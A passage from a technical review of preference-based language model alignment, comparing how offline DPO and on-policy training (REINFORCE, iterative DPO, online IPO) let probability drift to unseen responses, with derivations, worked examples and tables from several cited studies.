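Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had used a similar example earlier. Their reference policy also splits its probability equally between two responses and never gives a third. The dataset contains one comparison, which the first response wins. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained policy's probabilities for the first and second responses, the DPO loss is

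$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is positive. A policy that gives the first response 10% probability and the third 90% therefore minimises the loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot find every policy that does so.

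Song and colleagues object that this example needs a judge who always prefers the first response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would take an infinite difference in reward. Their own example avoids this problem because it has finite rewards and small errors.

Xu and colleagues describe which policies minimise the loss, but Ma and colleagues object that training has to reach a policy through a sequence of steps from the reference policy. In a softmax, each step changes a response's probability by an amount proportional to that probability. A response that starts at exactly zero therefore stays there throughout DPO training, so training cannot reach the policy that puts 90% on the third response.

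Both arguments are correct, but neither shows what happens in a language model. A softmax with finite scores never outputs an exact zero, so Ma and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to any response. For the same reason, the divergence in the three-response example would be finite. If C started with a probability of 1 in 10 billion instead of zero, the drifted policy's reverse KL divergence would be about 8.5 nats.

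The loss can also fail to restrain the policy when the reference policy gives every relevant response some probability, as Song and colleagues show with a second construction. In a mild version, all responses have the same true reward, but one has a reference probability of 1 in 100 million, and the policy's implied reward for it is too high by 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy puts more than 99% of its probability on that response. Yet the mean squared error over reference samples is less than one in ten million, because the response almost never occurs among them. A dataset of 100,000 sampled responses would have about a 0.1% chance of containing it.

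Ma and colleagues' equations suggest a partial answer to the separate question of whether gradient descent finds such a policy. If each response's score changes almost independently of the others, as they assume, the probabilities of all responses outside the dataset grow or shrink by the same factor. If these probabilities initially sum to one half, each can at most double, because their sum cannot exceed one. A response that starts at a probability of 1 in 100 million therefore stays negligible.

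This is more reassuring than the theorem about zeros, but it depends entirely on the scores being independent. Language models share parameters between responses, so one response outside the data can gain far more probability than another, as "Yes" did when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never".

The toy experiments on each side leave the question open. Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept them unlikely, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its KL penalty.

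Ma and colleagues used 20 prompts and 20 responses, assigned similar merit to responses near the best one, and randomly removed a share of the prompt-response combinations from the data. They saw no apparent problem with the removed responses and suggest that the earlier result came from an extreme design, in which one response was best and all the rest were equal. Their DPO baseline had a reward of 4.28 with nothing removed, 3.98 with 20% removed and 4.71 with 40% removed. These are rewards rather than probabilities, and they show no steady trend, which suggests that noise is as large as any effect of coverage.

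The two groups disagree more about what causes the problem than about how to fix it. Ma and colleagues also suggest that PPO's advantage on unseen responses may come from the penalty that keeps the trained policy near the reference policy, rather than from PPO's loss.

### When movement outside the data helps

Responses outside the dataset can also be better than those in it. In an example described earlier, Song and colleagues give three responses the feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the data contain only the first two. The third vector is twice the second minus the first. If reward is a linear function of the features, then

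$$r_3 = 2r_2 - r_1,$$

so the third response beats the second by exactly as much as the second beats the first. Comparisons between the first two responses therefore determine where the third one ranks, although no judge has ever seen it.

Suppose the three rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference policy gives each response one third, and $\beta$ is 4. The optimal policy gives them about 7%, 23% and 70%. Both responses in the dataset lose probability and the best response gains it, which is what the developers would want. (As printed, the example has its reward weights the other way round, which makes the first response the best. The claim that the third response gains holds only with the weights swapped.)

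Here the dataset lacks a third of the responses, but it still covers the features, because its two feature vectors span the whole plane. Covering features can be far easier than covering responses. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell while that of the best response rose.

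They then removed the features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another. This version had 500 responses, and the data covered half of them. The average probability of uncovered responses rose under DPO, regardless of how good those responses were.

That rise is hard to explain from the loss alone. If every response has its own score, all scores start equal, and training uses plain gradient descent, each step adds to one covered response's score exactly what it subtracts from another's. The covered scores spread out while their average stays the same, and because the exponential function is convex, the covered responses' total share can only grow. Some other detail of the run, such as an unequal starting policy, must have caused the rise. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of harmful drift than it first appears, but its main point still holds that without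 shared features, any gain by an unseen response is unrelated to its quality.

The successful experiment was also set up favourably, since the true reward was linear in the features the policy used. Nobody knows how often anything similar holds for a language model.

### Which responses the data must contain

Including good responses in the dataset is safer than relying on extrapolation. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. One of their theorems states that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the data distribution gives that response no weight. They conclude that DPO cannot promote an excellent answer that appears in no pair.

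The theorem is too strong for a real model because its proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio separately, which ignores both normalisation and shared parameters. In the experiments above, unseen responses often gained or lost probability. We can still make the weaker claim that an unseen response's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other responses, because the DPO gradient contains no term for the unseen response.

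Under the same simplification, Pan and colleagues show that a response in the data gains probability if it beats its rivals there more often than the current policy's implied rewards predict, and loses probability if it beats them less often. Training can therefore correct the policy whether it overrates or underrates a response in the data, but it provides no such correction when the policy overrates a response outside the data.

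They also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This formula doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. If neither distribution covers a response, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine its value.

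Pan and colleagues infer from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, the solution is $\pi_w$, so DPO reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. At the values of $\beta$ that developers normally use, the limit is looser. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and the better one makes up 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises each response's ratio of chosen to rejected probability to the tenth power, and the policy gives the better response a probability of 99.97%. DPO can therefore do better than the average chosen response, but among covered responses it can do no better than the best one.

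Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had gone through supervised finetuning but no preference training. For each prompt, they collected five responses from existing datasets and other models, ranked them with a reward model, and paired responses of different ranks. The table lists win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length and averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

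| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap within a pair, so Pan and colleagues ran further comparisons to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with only 0.8 to 1.4 from widening the gap with identical chosen responses.

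This is good evidence that DPO data should contain strong responses, at least for this model and this test. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, however, all seven combinations scored below the starting model on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Stronger chosen responses mostly made the drop smaller.

The experiments measured quality, not log-probabilities, so they don't show whether improving the chosen responses reduces drift. They also don't show that rejected responses are unimportant for preventing it. Pan and colleagues varied how bad the rejected responses were, but for coverage it matters more whether those responses include the bad ones that the policy is becoming likely to give. Developers cannot list these in advance because they depend on how training changes the policy. Sampling from the current policy adds them to the data as they become likely.

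## How does sampling from the current policy limit drift?

On-policy training repeats a loop:

1. The current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, another language model or a person scores the responses or picks the better of two.
3. An algorithm such as REINFORCE or DPO updates the policy on the labelled responses.
4. The updated policy generates the responses for the next batch.

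*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the DPO version of this loop iterative DPO.

Sampling from the current policy limits drift in three ways. First, training lowers a bad response's probability only as often as the policy produces it. Second, a bad response that gains probability starts to appear in the samples, where a judge can give it a low score. Third, a KL penalty computed on fresh samples acts on the responses the policy currently produces, whether or not they are in any dataset.

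### Rare responses get few pushes

Suppose each response $i$ has its own score $z_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. When the policy gives response $j$, REINFORCE changes the scores by $\eta r_j$ times the gradient of $\log p_j$, where $r_j$ is the reward. That gradient is $1-p_j$ for the score of $j$ itself and $-p_i$ for every other score. Averaging over the responses the policy might give, we get

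$$\Delta z_i = \eta\sum_j p_j r_j\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-p_i\big) = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r), \qquad \bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same response and 0 otherwise, and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Implementations usually subtract a baseline, often the batch mean, from the reward to make the updates less noisy. A fixed baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradient of $\log p_j$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

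The squeezing example had four responses, A to D. Suppose D has a reward of −1 and the others 0, so that $\bar r$ is −0.01, and let $\eta = 1$.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Score change when a fixed dataset supplies D | +0.60 | +0.25 | +0.14 | −0.99 |
| Average score change with fresh samples | +0.0060 | +0.0025 | +0.0014 | −0.0099 |

On average, each change with fresh samples is one hundredth of the change with fixed data, because the policy gives D once in 100 draws. The push also weakens as D becomes rarer. Five steps against D on fixed data left A with 98% of the probability, while five average on-policy steps leave it with 60.5%. After about 200 such steps, the four probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.0025, close to the result of a single step on fixed data. A run that draws one response per step would sample D only about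 once in those 200 steps.

The two rows of score changes have the same proportions, so fresh sampling moves the policy along the same path more slowly and doesn't remove the squeezing effect. If training continued until D became as rare as it would with fixed data, A would have taken about as much probability from B and C. Fresh sampling limits drift because training normally ends long before that point.

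If A were the bad response instead, the average step would be 0.60 times the fixed-data step. On-policy training therefore mostly pushes down bad responses that are common, which spreads probability over the alternatives instead of concentrating it. However, it also gives little reinforcement to good responses that the policy rarely gives. For example, with a reward of +1, D's score would rise by only 0.0099 per step.

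Some implementations divide the rewards by their standard deviation, which weakens the protection. In this example, the standard deviation in a large batch is about 0.1, so the division makes the steps ten times as large. The push against D is then a tenth as strong as it is in training on fixed data.

In a real network, the average update is a sum over all responses of $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, so each response is weighted by $\pi(y)$ even when responses don't have independent scores. For long responses, the weight that matters in practice is how often the policy gives a certain kind of response. If one answer in 100 contains a certain mistake, about one sample in 100 will push against it.

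### Fresh samples show where the probability went

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) considers a bad response to which the policy gives a probability of at least $p$, close to 1, but which the source of the training data never produces. No update then directly lowers that response's probability, and while it stays at $p$ or above, the best response can have a probability of at most $1-p$. Sampling from the current policy eases the problem because it soon produces the bad response, and training can then lower that response's probability directly.

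The earlier example with the answers "No", "Never" and "Yes" illustrates this. The model started with probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and training only on the pair that prefers "No" to "Never" sent "Yes" to 87%. Suppose that the policy generates the answers instead, and that a reward model gives "No" 1, "Never" 0.5 and "Yes" 0. The average REINFORCE update now moves the hidden state by

$$\eta\sum_i p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,u_i,$$

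where $u_i$ is the unembedding of answer $i$. With $\eta = 1$, the first step raises the scores of "No" and "Never" by 0.089 and 0.083 and lowers that of "Yes" by 0.078. "Yes" makes up only 6% of the samples, but its reward is furthest below the average. By the time "No" reaches 83%, "Never" is at 15% and "Yes" at 2%.

Sampling from the current policy adds the information about "Yes" that the single pair lacked, but only if the judge scores "Yes" correctly. If a reward model wrongly scored "Yes" highest, training would shift the policy towards "Yes".

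The strength of the correction also depends on the response's probability. If one response has a reward of −1 and all others 0, each step lowers its score by $\eta\,p(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is its probability. With $\eta = 1$, that is 0.01 at a probability of 1%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, but only 0.01 at 99%. Once a bad response has nearly taken over, almost every sample is that response, so there is rarely a better one to compare it with. On-policy sampling therefore works best if it corrects the response before then.

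### A penalty that follows the policy

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning lowers the reward of each sampled response by $\beta$ times its log-ratio of policy to reference policy. Suppose training has raised a response's probability from 1 in a million to 10%. Its log-ratio is 11.5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 1.15 from its reward each time the policy samples it. The penalty applies even if the reward model gives the response a high score and no dataset contains it.

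Consider again the policy that drifted while its DPO loss fell. The chosen response went from 0.30 to 0.20, the rejected one from 0.20 to 0.02, and all other responses from 0.50 to 0.78. If we treat the others as one response, the penalty alone changes the three scores by

$$+0.13\,\eta\beta, \qquad +0.05\,\eta\beta, \qquad -0.18\,\eta\beta.$$

It acts most strongly on the responses that gained, which have no term in the DPO loss.

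The penalty also raises the probability of the rejected response, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy whether a change is useful or harmful.

This mechanism needs fresh samples but no new labels, so Song and colleagues could add it to DPO in HyPO without collecting more judgments.

### Mode-seeking: fast movement between likely responses

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the success of both on-policy sampling and negative gradients to mode-seeking objectives. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and a mode-seeking objective quickly concentrates probability on some of the good responses instead of raising the probability of all of them together.

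They compare two ways of training a policy $p$ towards a target $q$. Minimising the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, changes the scores in one gradient step by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\Big[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big],$$

and minimising the forward divergence, as supervised finetuning on samples from the target does, changes them by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(q_i-p_i).$$

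If $q$ is the optimal policy of the RLHF objective, the reverse step is the average REINFORCE step with the KL penalty, apart from a factor of $\beta$. This holds because the reward is then $\beta\log(q_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$ plus a constant. Subtracting the penalty leaves $\beta\log(q_i/p_i)$ plus the same constant, which drops out when we subtract the average.

Suppose A and B are equally good and C is bad. The table shows one step of each kind with $\eta = 1$.

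| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Target | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| After a reverse KL step | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| After a forward KL step | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The reverse step takes more probability from C and gives most of it to A, which overshoots its target. B is just as good as A but gains little because the policy rarely produces it. In this simple setting, both objectives would reach the target if training continued long enough. Tajwar and colleagues focus on the intermediate steps because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

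Their claim that the reverse step is faster needs some care because it compares two different losses at the same learning rate, and a developer could raise the rate for one of them. The difference in where the probability goes is more robust. The factor $p_i$ makes the reverse step fast between responses the policy already gives often, and very slow for a good response it almost never gives.

Tajwar and colleagues also count offline losses with a negative gradient, such as DPO, as mode-seeking, because these losses move probability from rejected responses disproportionately to the policy's most likely ones. This is the squeezing effect, which they treat as an advantage, and it is one if the most likely response is good. They prove that the negative gradient makes chosen responses more likely when the average inner product between the gradients of chosen and rejected responses is zero or negative.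 *DPO-Shift* reported a positive average on UltraFeedback, so the guarantee wouldn't apply there.

Moving probability quickly is compatible with controlling where it goes, because the destination depends on the rewards of the sampled responses. When a fixed dataset rejects D, A gains whatever its quality. Suppose A is in fact mediocre, with a reward of −0.5, while D has −1 and B and C have 0. The average on-policy step with $\eta = 1$ then changes the four scores by

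$$-0.11, \qquad +0.08, \qquad +0.04, \qquad -0.01.$$

The probability of A now falls. A larger learning rate would move more probability in the same direction, and the next batch would show whether that direction was still right. Tajwar and colleagues describe sampling and a loss with a negative gradient as complementary, because sampling provides coverage of the responses and the negative gradient helps the model learn more from each set of samples.

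### Which mechanisms survive in on-policy DPO?

DPO doesn't use rewards directly, so we need to derive its average step separately. Suppose the policy draws two responses independently and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$. With independent scores, a DPO step raises the chosen response's score by $\eta\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. Averaging over draws and judgments gives

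$$\Delta z_i = 2\eta\beta\,p_i\sum_j p_j\big[P_{ij}-\sigma(\beta m_{ij})\big],$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the margin of $i$ over $j$. At the start of training every margin is zero, and the sum equals the response's win rate against the policy's own samples, minus one half.

The limit on downward pushes still applies because the factor $p_i$ remains. Suppose D loses every comparison with A, B and C, and those three tie with one another. The first average step is then exactly $\beta$ times the REINFORCE step in the table of score changes, so D's score falls by $0.0099\beta$. A fixed pair that rejects D would lower it by $0.5\beta$, about 50 times as much.

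Sampling pairs from the current policy still exposes bad responses too, because any response the policy gives often will appear in pairs and lose to better ones. But a pair of identical responses has no effect, so DPO also has trouble once the policy almost always gives the same response.

Whether the penalty remains depends on how the judge labels the pairs. If the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ 73% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the term in brackets reaches zero at a margin of 10. Beyond that, the update lowers $i$ relative to $j$, even though the judge still prefers $i$ in most comparisons. For small differences, the step is approximately $\beta/2$ times the REINFORCE step with its KL penalty. On a fixed dataset, DPO's implicit penalty applies only to the listed responses, but sampling from the current policy extends it to whatever responses the policy generates.

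Many implementations instead always treat the higher-scoring response as the preferred one, including the on-policy DPO that Tajwar and colleagues tested. $P_{ij}$ is then 1 for the better response, and the term in brackets shrinks as the margin grows but stays positive. Nothing in the loss pulls the policy back, so a developer who wants to restrain it has to add a separate KL penalty or stop training early.

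Pan and colleagues analyse a mixed version in which only the rejected responses come from the current policy and the chosen ones stay fixed. They show that for small $\beta$ its gradient is close to that of supervised finetuning on the chosen responses, plus a term that penalises divergence from the reference policy. This is because all pairs then have nearly the same weight, so the updates that lower the probability of the policy's own samples average to zero. A baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged for the same reason.

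With independent scores, the remaining update changes response $i$'s score in proportion to its share of the chosen responses minus its current probability. If a bad response has drifted to 10% probability and is never chosen, its score therefore falls, even if no one has judged it. The score of a good response missing from the chosen set falls in the same way, so the result depends heavily on which responses are chosen.

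### How coverage improves from round to round

The calculations so far concern single steps. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* how quickly a whole run of on-policy DPO approaches the optimal policy. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy generates $n$ pairs and a judge labels them. The next policy minimises the DPO loss on these new pairs alone, with the original policy as the reference in every round.

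They treat a response as a single action and consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numerical features and $\theta$ holds the trainable weights, which start at zero. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards.
- The optimal policy has this form, and its weights $\theta^*$ lie within a distance $R$ of zero.
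- Among the optimal policy's responses, the features vary in every direction.
- The coverage constant grows with distance from $\theta^*$ in a sufficiently regular way.

Their coverage constant compares features instead of individual responses. It is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction, the variance of the features under the optimal policy is at most $C$ times their variance under the policy that generates the data. Let $C(r)$ be the largest value of this constant when the data come from a policy whose weights are within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Then $C(0) = 1$, and $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$ but can be far smaller.

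The central result is that, with high probability, a round that starts at distance $r_k$ from the target ends within a distance $r_{k+1}$ that satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. A policy closer to the optimum generates more informative pairs, and these bring the next policy closer still. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

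The table shows the effect for $R = 5$, with $C(r)$ equal to its upper bound $e^{2r}$ and the batch size chosen so that $r_{k+1}^2 = 0.00025\,C(r_k)$. The last column gives the result of the same formula when the same total number of pairs comes from the initial policy alone.

| Round | Coverage constant at the start | Distance after the round, fresh pairs | Distance with initial-policy pairs only |
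|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.17 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.019 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.016 | 1.17 |

With pairs from the initial policy, matching the fourth round would take about 21,000 batches instead of four.

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for offline learning. In the worst case, any method that uses only labelled pairs from the initial policy, including DPO, has an error of at least a constant times $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the initial coverage constant. The proof uses an initial policy that puts most of its probability on one response, while the optimal policy is nearly uniform. With ten responses, for example, the initial policy might give one of them 94% and the others 0.6% each. A given unlikely response then appears in about 1.3% of the pairs, compared with 19% if the pairs came from a uniform policy.

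To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, offline learning needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, while on-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 22{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring all other factors, offline learning needs 2.2 million pairs and on-policy DPO needs 86,000.

The theorem applies to drift as well as quality because the squared distance also bounds the reverse KL divergence from the trained policy to the optimal one. This divergence would be large if the trained policy had moved much probability to bad responses, even if those responses had never appeared in a pair.

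It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a language model. The first batch still comes from the initial policy, so on-policy DPO also needs a batch large enough for the initial coverage constant before it makes progress. If the judge is wrong, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The constants in the proof are also so large that, with ten features and $\beta = 0.2$, each batch in the table would need more than 28 billion pairs. The theorem is better evidence for why fresh data become more useful over time than for how many samples a developer needs.

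It also matters that the reference policy stays fixed. Some methods replace it with the latest policy after every round, which seems natural but weakens the penalty. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

as if $\beta$ had been divided by $K$. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$ was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Five rounds with a moving reference would put 98% on the third response.

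Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward and updates its reference policy every round. When they used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a corrected version of REBEL, which subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned, the win rate rose every round and reached 44.1%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the final gap is only about one point, and win rates don't measure whether the policy's probabilities had begun to collapse.

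## What happened when fixed responses were replaced by fresh ones?

Experiments described as tests of on-policy data make two kinds of comparison. Some replace responses from people or other models with responses sampled from the initial policy, and others keep sampling new responses as the model trains. Most measured the quality of the trained model's outputs, and few tracked how its probability mass shifted.

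### Starting probabilities in a toy model

Yan and colleagues compared sources of data using the toy network described earlier, in which eight of the ten responses appeared in preference pairs. They gave responses a starting probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data, and ran DPO with all four combinations of likely and unlikely chosen and rejected responses. The pairs stayed the same throughout, so the likely responses represent data from the initial policy rather than fresh samples.

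When both kinds of response started at a probability of 0.12, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability moved to the two unseen responses. Other combinations of starting probabilities did worse. Yan and colleagues explain that a rejected response with a high starting probability takes longer to become rare, which delays the harmful stage of training. This agrees with the squeezing calculation, in which rejecting a common response initially spreads its probability over the alternatives.

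The toy experiment measures drift directly, because with only ten responses the probability of the unseen ones can be read off. It also keeps the quality and authorship of the responses fixed, which is hard to do with a real model. But the starting probabilities must sum to one, so the four runs also differ in how much probability the unseen responses start with. If all eight responses in the data start at 0.12, the two unseen ones share 0.04. If all eight start at 0.02, the unseen ones share 0.84, and in the mixed cases they share 0.44. The "off-policy" network therefore had most of its probability outside the data before DPO began. Its unseen responses were also by far the most likely ones, and squeezing moves probability toward the most likely responses. A fairer test would give the unseen responses the same starting share in every run.

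### The same four combinations on mathematics

Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They built the on-policy pairs by having the 33B model write eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 pick the best and the worst, given the standard solution. This gave 5,826 pairs. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's own solutions as the chosen responses and the output of an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones. Each run made one pass over the pairs.

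GPT-4 then graded the trained models on 2,000 held-out MATH problems and 1,072 problems from SuperCLUE-Math, a test not used in training. The table lists the percentage of answers that received full marks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
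| Dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Averaged over the two tests, the 13B model scored 32.2% before training, 37.1% after training on Baichuan pairs and 26.8% after training on pairs with no Baichuan response. For the 33B model the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%. (The 13B averages match the scores in the table only if the weights of the two tests are swapped. Weighted by number of problems, they would be about 20%, 24% and 16%, so the order is the same.)

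The large effect is in the 13B model, but its "on-policy" pairs came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues reused the larger model's solutions because the 13B model could not write enough good ones. They argue that the two models produce nearly the same distribution of outputs, but their log-probabilities suggest otherwise. On the same chosen solutions, the 33B model averaged −0.36 per token and the 13B model −0.92, a difference of 56 nats over 100 tokens. The 13B model may have improved because it was learning from a stronger related model. In the 33B model, which did train on its own solutions, the advantage over fully off-policy pairs was under one point on average and zero on SuperCLUE-Math. Its 1.3-point advantage on MATH could be due to chance, given a test of 2,000 problems.

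The sources also differ in more than their probability under the model. A dataset solution and a Qwen answer differ in style as well as correctness, so a model can learn to tell them apart without learning any mathematics. GPT-4 both selected the Baichuan pairs and graded the final answers, which may favour models trained on its selections. The results are still a useful warning against the common recipe of using the dataset's solution as the chosen response and the model's own wrong answer as the rejected one. This recipe raised the 33B model's MATH score by 3.5 points but lowered its score on the other test by 7.3 points.

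### What the log-probabilities did

The scores measure quality. Yan and colleagues also report evidence closer to drift, the average log-probability per token of the training responses before and after DPO. The table gives the changes.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B, chosen | 13B, rejected | 33B, chosen | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
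| Dataset solution | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Yan and colleagues point out that the probability of rejected responses fell least when both responses came from Baichuan, the model being trained, and they credit this for the better scores. But this was also the only combination in which the chosen responses lost probability, which is how likelihood displacement is usually defined.

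Neither fact is good evidence about drift. With the Baichuan pairs, the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by only 0.009 nats per token in the 13B model and 0.001 in the 33B model, against 0.13 to 0.36 with the other pairs. Such a small separation doesn't require a large fall in any response's probability. The rise of the dataset solutions can be explained by their low starting log-probability, about −1.3 to −1.7 nats per token. A less likely response tends to have a larger gradient, which makes it harder for coupling with the rejected response to pull it down. Whether a chosen response's probability rises or falls therefore depends on who wrote it, so comparing the direction of change between data sources can mislead. This study measured the probability of unseen responses only in the toy model.

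Yan and colleagues also compared offline DPO with PPO, which samples as it trains, on Chinese poems and advertising slogans. They used a set of rules to score features such as rhyme and line count. PPO did better on six of the seven measures, including tone pattern (0.82 against 0.75) and title (1.00 against 0.78), while DPO was slightly better at producing the right number of lines. These results are again scores, and the two methods differ in their loss as well as their data.

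### One loss, two sources of responses

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Shangmin Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed an online version of DPO in which the current policy generates every response in a batch. Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both their online and offline runs.

The experiments used T5X models, a family of older language models from Google. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, called the golden model, simulated the human judge and relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used this proxy to judge fresh responses from the policy. Both the proxy and the policy had 770 million parameters. Finally, the golden model compared each trained policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent.

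The online runs thus had no extra judgments to learn from, so an advantage for them was not a foregone conclusion.

Policies move further from the finetuned starting model the longer they train, so Tang and colleagues compared win rates at equal reverse KL divergence from that model. Under both online and offline training, the win rate rose with the divergence and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At a given divergence the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and Anthropic's helpfulness data than for Anthropic's harmlessness data and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side votes on chatbots. The offline curves pooled many settings of the learning rate, the penalty and the length of training, while the online runs used a single setting, so a lack of tuning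 is unlikely to explain the offline policies' lower win rates.

The matched comparison also provides indirect evidence about drift. If two policies have moved equally far from the reference and one produces worse responses, more of that policy's movement either failed to improve its responses or made them worse.

Tang and colleagues had finetuned the starting model on both responses from every pair, for three to four passes over the data, and they treat the fixed pairs as approximately samples from that model. Their offline condition therefore used data close to what the initial policy would produce. The advantage of online training came from continuing to sample during training, not merely from replacing responses that were unlikely under the starting model with likely ones.

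### The same responses in a different order

An online run trains on more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, and this alone might explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run, about 128,000 for a standard run of 4,000 steps, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs offline.

A new policy trained on the pairs in their original order must repeat the online run exactly, because the starting point, the loss and every update are the same. Tang and colleagues confirmed this up to small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs without changing the responses or labels, most of the advantage disappeared, and the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed dataset. The exception was Chat Arena, where shuffled data came close to the online result. Performance dropped only when the order was substantially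 disturbed.

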